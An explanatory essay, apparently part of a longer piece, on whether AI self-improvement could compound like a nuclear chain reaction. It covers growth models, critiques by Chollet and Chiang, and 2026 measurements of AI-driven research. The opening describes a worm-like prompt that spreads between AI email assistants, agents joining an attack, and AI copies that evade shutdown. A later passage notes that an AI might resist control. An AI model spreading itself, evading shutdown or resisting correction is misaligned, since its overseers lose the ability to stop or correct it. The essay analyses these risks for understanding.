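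Even a single message can replicate. Guan and colleagues cite RAGworm, by Stav Cohen and colleagues (2025), a text that spreads between AI email assistants when one assistant includes it in a message that another reads. The assistants can copy it without a person opening the email. In the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, by contrast, about 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents joined in, according to the evaluation group METR. Those agents were already running, so a behaviour spread among them without creating new copies.

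Light copies depend on a company's model, so the company can stop them by cutting off access, perhaps thousands at once. A worm that carries its own weights is slower and easier to spot, but no provider can switch it off. Futurism reports that Jeffrey Ladish, Palisade's director, fears nobody will be able to shut down an AI that has copied itself to thousands of computers. People got rid of Slammer and Code Red, which also had no central switch, by filtering traffic and repairing machines. An agent that can exploit many flaws would require many more repairs.

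## Whether AI capability could grow like a chain reaction

Computer worms show that the number of programs can grow exponentially, but if an AI agent is copied a thousand times, each copy is only as capable as the original. If Casado's claim is about self-improvement, it means that AI can't keep making itself more capable.

The number of copies matters when the copies can do AI research. A company that can run a thousand copies of a good AI researcher has a thousand researchers, and together they may build a better model. Whether they do depends on how much improvement the extra research produces.

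Ability is also harder to measure than the number of copies. Chess programs have improved at a fairly steady pace on the Elo scale, the usual rating system. But *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) points out that Elo is logarithmic, so the same progress is exponential when measured by a program's odds of beating a fixed opponent. Whether intelligence grows "exponentially" therefore depends on the scale. It is more useful to ask whether each improvement speeds up later ones enough to offset the growing difficulty of research.

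### Good's machine and Fermi's reactor

In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good imagined a machine that surpassed every human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better ones, and Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion. He took for granted that better designers would keep finding large improvements.

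In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argued that whether AI capability grows like a chain reaction depends on the return on investing intelligence in more intelligence. He compared this return with k, the neutron multiplication factor in a nuclear reactor. If the equivalent of k for AI is below 1, each improvement leads to smaller ones and progress fizzles out. If it is slightly above 1, AI gradually speeds up economic growth. If it is far above 1, an AI that can rewrite its software or obtain more hardware improves very quickly. Waiting for new chip factories would slow this down, much as delayed neutrons slowed the chain reaction in Fermi's reactor.

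Yudkowsky said he was not arguing by analogy, and he described two differences that make AI look harder to control than a nuclear reactor. Unlike uranium, an AI might resist attempts to control it. Fermi also understood neutrons well enough to calculate which layer of uranium would make his reactor critical, and nobody can do a comparable calculation for AI.

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, proposes a number that researchers could in principle measure:

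R_AI = g / σ

Here g is how much a small advance in AI's research ability raises the productivity of later research, and σ is how much harder that advance makes further progress. If an advance makes research 3 per cent more productive and the remaining problems 5 per cent harder, R_AI is 0.6 and the effect fades. If research instead becomes 6 per cent more productive, R_AI is 1.2 and the effect compounds.

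Rapid progress is possible whether or not the AI industry has crossed the threshold, because extra money and chips can speed up research without changing R_AI. An industry that has just crossed it might look quite ordinary, because the compounding starts slowly.

The rate of growth also depends on how long each new model takes to develop. Burtsev finds that the effect of an advance can grow no faster than ln R_AI divided by that time, the same formula that gives the growth rate of an epidemic. With an R_AI of 1.5 and a six-month cycle, the effect would take at least ten months to double.

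Companies also learn from one another. Suppose each of two companies has an R_AI of 0.7 from its own advances and gains another 0.4 from its rival's. Neither could sustain the process alone, but together they have an R_AI of 1.1.

### Proofs that it can't happen

Casado didn't name the theoretical studies that he said rule out recursive self-improvement, but there are several likely candidates.

He invoked the halting problem himself about eleven minutes earlier, when he told The Cognitive Revolution that nobody can reliably detect a hidden backdoor in a program. Turing proved that no program can tell, for every program, whether that program will ever stop. Similar results apply to most questions about what programs do, so an AI can't have a general method for proving that its successor is better. But it doesn't need one, since developers already improve their models by testing them.

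François Chollet, who created the Keras software for building neural networks, has used the "no free lunch" theorem to argue against an intelligence explosion. The theorem states that no problem-solving method beats random guessing when averaged over all possible problems. Yudkowsky replied in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017) that this average includes a vast number of problems without any pattern. If every sequence of coin flips is equally likely, a thousand heads in a row don't help you predict the next flip. In the real world they suggest a biased coin, and a method that takes this into account will beat random guessing. The theorem also applies to people and chimpanzees, so it can't show that differences in intelligence are unimportant.

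A study of "model collapse" may be the most likely candidate, since it was fairly new when Casado spoke. In *The Curse of Recursion* (2023), Ilia Shumailov and colleagues found that models trained on the output of earlier models stop reproducing rare cases and get worse with each generation. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues found in 2024 that keeping the original human data and adding the models' output to it can prevent this. The original result applies to one way of training models and doesn't cover an AI that designs a better training method.

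Another argument against runaway growth comes from computer science, where many problems need exponentially more computing for each further step of progress. Yudkowsky illustrates this with an AI whose gain is the natural logarithm of the work it puts in. With 1,000 units of work, it gains 6.91. If it adds that gain to its work, the next gain is larger by less than 0.01. This AI's growth would stall, but only because the example assumes such steeply diminishing returns. Whether returns in AI research diminish that steeply has to be measured.

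### Chollet and Chiang

In a 2017 essay, Chollet argues more broadly that intelligence depends on a body, an environment and a culture as well as a brain. A human brain in an octopus's body might not survive for long, and children who grow up outside human society don't develop normal human abilities. Yudkowsky calls the essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion* in his reply, but Chollet lists it on his website as *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion*, a claim his arguments can better support.

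Yudkowsky answered with the example of Go. The program AlphaGo learned from a large collection of human games. Less than two years later, AlphaGo Zero used none and became far better than any human in three days of playing against itself. This shows that a program can sometimes do without accumulated human knowledge, but Go is an unusually easy case. Its rules determine who won, whereas a researcher with a new idea for an AI model may need an expensive experiment to find out whether it works.

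Chollet has a better argument in an interview excerpt, AI Podcast Clips' *François Chollet*. His argument is about how strong the feedback is. He accepts that self-improving systems are real, but says they don't usually explode, because improving one part turns another into the bottleneck.

The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang made a similar case in a 2021 New Yorker essay, *Why Computers Won't Make Themselves Smarter*. One of his examples is a compiler, a program that translates the code people write into instructions a computer can run. A compiler that produces faster programs can compile itself to run faster, and repeating the process brings no further gain until a programmer thinks of another improvement. But Chiang thinks humanity as a whole has improved its own abilities, through tools and the work of many people over a long time.

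The compiler is a good example of self-improvement that stops, but it can't produce new ideas for improvement, which is work companies now give to AI agents. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) adds that recursive improvement doesn't require one AI to rewrite itself and can happen across a whole research organisation of people, AI agents and computers. This looks much like the process Chiang accepts for humanity, though it could be much faster.

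### A simple model

Let Q be all the research done so far and S the level of AI software. Suppose that:

S = Q^r

Each doubling of Q then doubles the software level r times. (This r is an exponent, not the growth rate in the earlier equations.) Now suppose that AI does all the research, at a speed proportional to S. With suitable units:

dQ/dt = Q^r

Q and S both start at 1, and one unit of time is how long the first doubling of Q would take at the starting speed.

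- If r is 0.5, then S = 1 + t/2. The software improves by the same amount in each unit of time, so every doubling takes twice as long as the one before.
- If r is 1, then S = e^t, which is ordinary exponential growth.
- If r is 2, then S = 1/(1 − t)². Each doubling takes about 71 per cent as long as the one before, and the equation reaches infinity at t = 1.

| r | First doubling of S | Second doubling | Third doubling |
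|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 0.29 | 0.21 | 0.15 |

The comparison with a chain reaction is only approximate. A chain reaction with a constant multiplication factor above 1 behaves like the case where r is 1. When r is above 1, growth is faster than in any such chain reaction. When r is below 1, AI still improves, but more and more slowly, whereas a fission reaction below its threshold dies out.

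In industries from farming to semiconductors, economists have found that steady progress takes ever more research. AI could still improve quickly if it supplied that extra research itself. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, make a rough estimate that amounts to an r of about 1, because the computing needed to reach a given level of ability fell to a third each year while research effort roughly tripled. An r of 1 is the border between growth that slows down and growth that speeds up, and the data are not nearly good enough to show which side AI is on.

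### What the exponent leaves out

AI doesn't do all the research yet. If people do half the work and AI makes the other half instantaneous, research goes only twice as fast.

The same limit applies to software. Suppose a training method has two stages that use equal amounts of computing. If AI cuts the computing needed for one stage to almost nothing, the whole method becomes only about twice as efficient. In a mathematical version of Chollet's argument, Cunningham and colleagues expect this kind of imbalance to produce "growth spurts" that end when the part AI can't improve becomes the bottleneck.

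Researchers also need chips to test their ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI spent about 90 per cent of its research computing in 2024 on experiments and 10 per cent on final training runs. If a company added a thousand AI researchers but no chips, they might spend most of their time waiting to run experiments. Some new algorithms help mainly in very large training runs, so a company can't benefit fully from them until it has more computing power.

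Money can loosen these limits. If a better model brings in more revenue, the company can buy more chips and build a still better model. This is also a feedback loop, but it is slower than one that involves only software. Companies also still get much of their money from investors betting on future progress.

The model also treats improvement as continuous, although a new AI system takes time to build. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* shows how much this matters. If each system's ability equals the previous system's ability plus the square of that ability, a sequence starting at 1 runs 1, 2, 6, 42, 1,806. Ability grows far faster than exponentially, but it is still finite after every cycle. It could reach infinity in a finite time only if the time per cycle shrank towards zero, which seems very unlikely when the work includes training large models.

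If the cycle time reaches a minimum and each cycle multiplies ability by the same factor, growth becomes a fast exponential and eventually levels off. AI progress may well follow Casado's sigmoid and still be dangerously fast. If AI merely made research ten times as fast, without changing the shape of the curve, a decade of progress would happen in a year, and laws and safety research might not keep up.

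### Measurements from 2026

Cunningham and colleagues judge that the feedback loops are "not currently strong enough" to sustain an acceleration without growth in outside inputs such as staff and training computing, though they seem to be getting stronger. Their calculation uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score:

1. They take the return to research as 1, from the estimate above.
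2. The index rises by about 6.5 points each time algorithms become 2.7 times as efficient.
3. The loop therefore sustains itself if one more point on the index makes research at least 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent, more productive.

When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, AI's effect on engineers' productivity was not clearly above zero. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic's engineers have since estimated that Claude makes them four times as productive, a gain of about 9 per cent per point, compounded. They would have had to become roughly ten times as productive to reach the threshold.

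This result depends heavily on uncertain estimates. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold estimate is very likely too high. The top figure in METR's survey of technical workers was a twofold gain, which would mean only about 4 per cent per point. But they also list an estimate that algorithms become ten times as efficient each year, rather than three times. If research effort still only triples, the threshold falls to about 7 per cent, below their figure of 9 per cent. Research effort has probably grown faster lately, though, which would raise the threshold again. In a note for METR (2026), two of these researchers call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

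AI is doing more of the work. Cunningham and colleagues cite Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which reports that the code each engineer added per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. When Anthropic compared decisions about research, Claude Mythos Preview did better than human researchers 64 per cent of the time, up from 50 per cent for the models of 2025. Willison (2026) reproduces an OpenAI chart in which the median researcher's daily spending on AI rises from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August. But lines of code and spending are poor measures of how much better the next model will be.

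AI has achieved less impressive results in tests where it works alone. In the NanoGPT speedrun, programmers compete to train a small language model as quickly as possible. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, 82 improvements had made the training 33 times as fast, and METR estimated that a further 1 per cent improvement took a person about 16 hours, most of it spent on ideas that failed. METR gave six AI models a version that people had already optimised heavily and let each spend up to $10,000, but they made only small contributions. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares such agents to robots that pick the low-hanging fruit. If that is all they can do, they will stop helping once the easy improvements run out.

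Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5 reports no sustained twofold acceleration. The writer Ramez Naam was sceptical that month, and read OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat.

Even an AI that did all the research would not prove Good right, because the remaining problems could become harder faster than the AI became better at solving them. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) proposes a stricter test. Each system in turn must help build a successor that can make a similar improvement with less work, or a larger one with the same resources. Companies could start by randomly assigning different generations of a model to similar research teams and measuring how much more the teams with the newer model achieve. Cunningham and colleagues say there is almost no evidence yet on that question, although their whole calculation depends on it.
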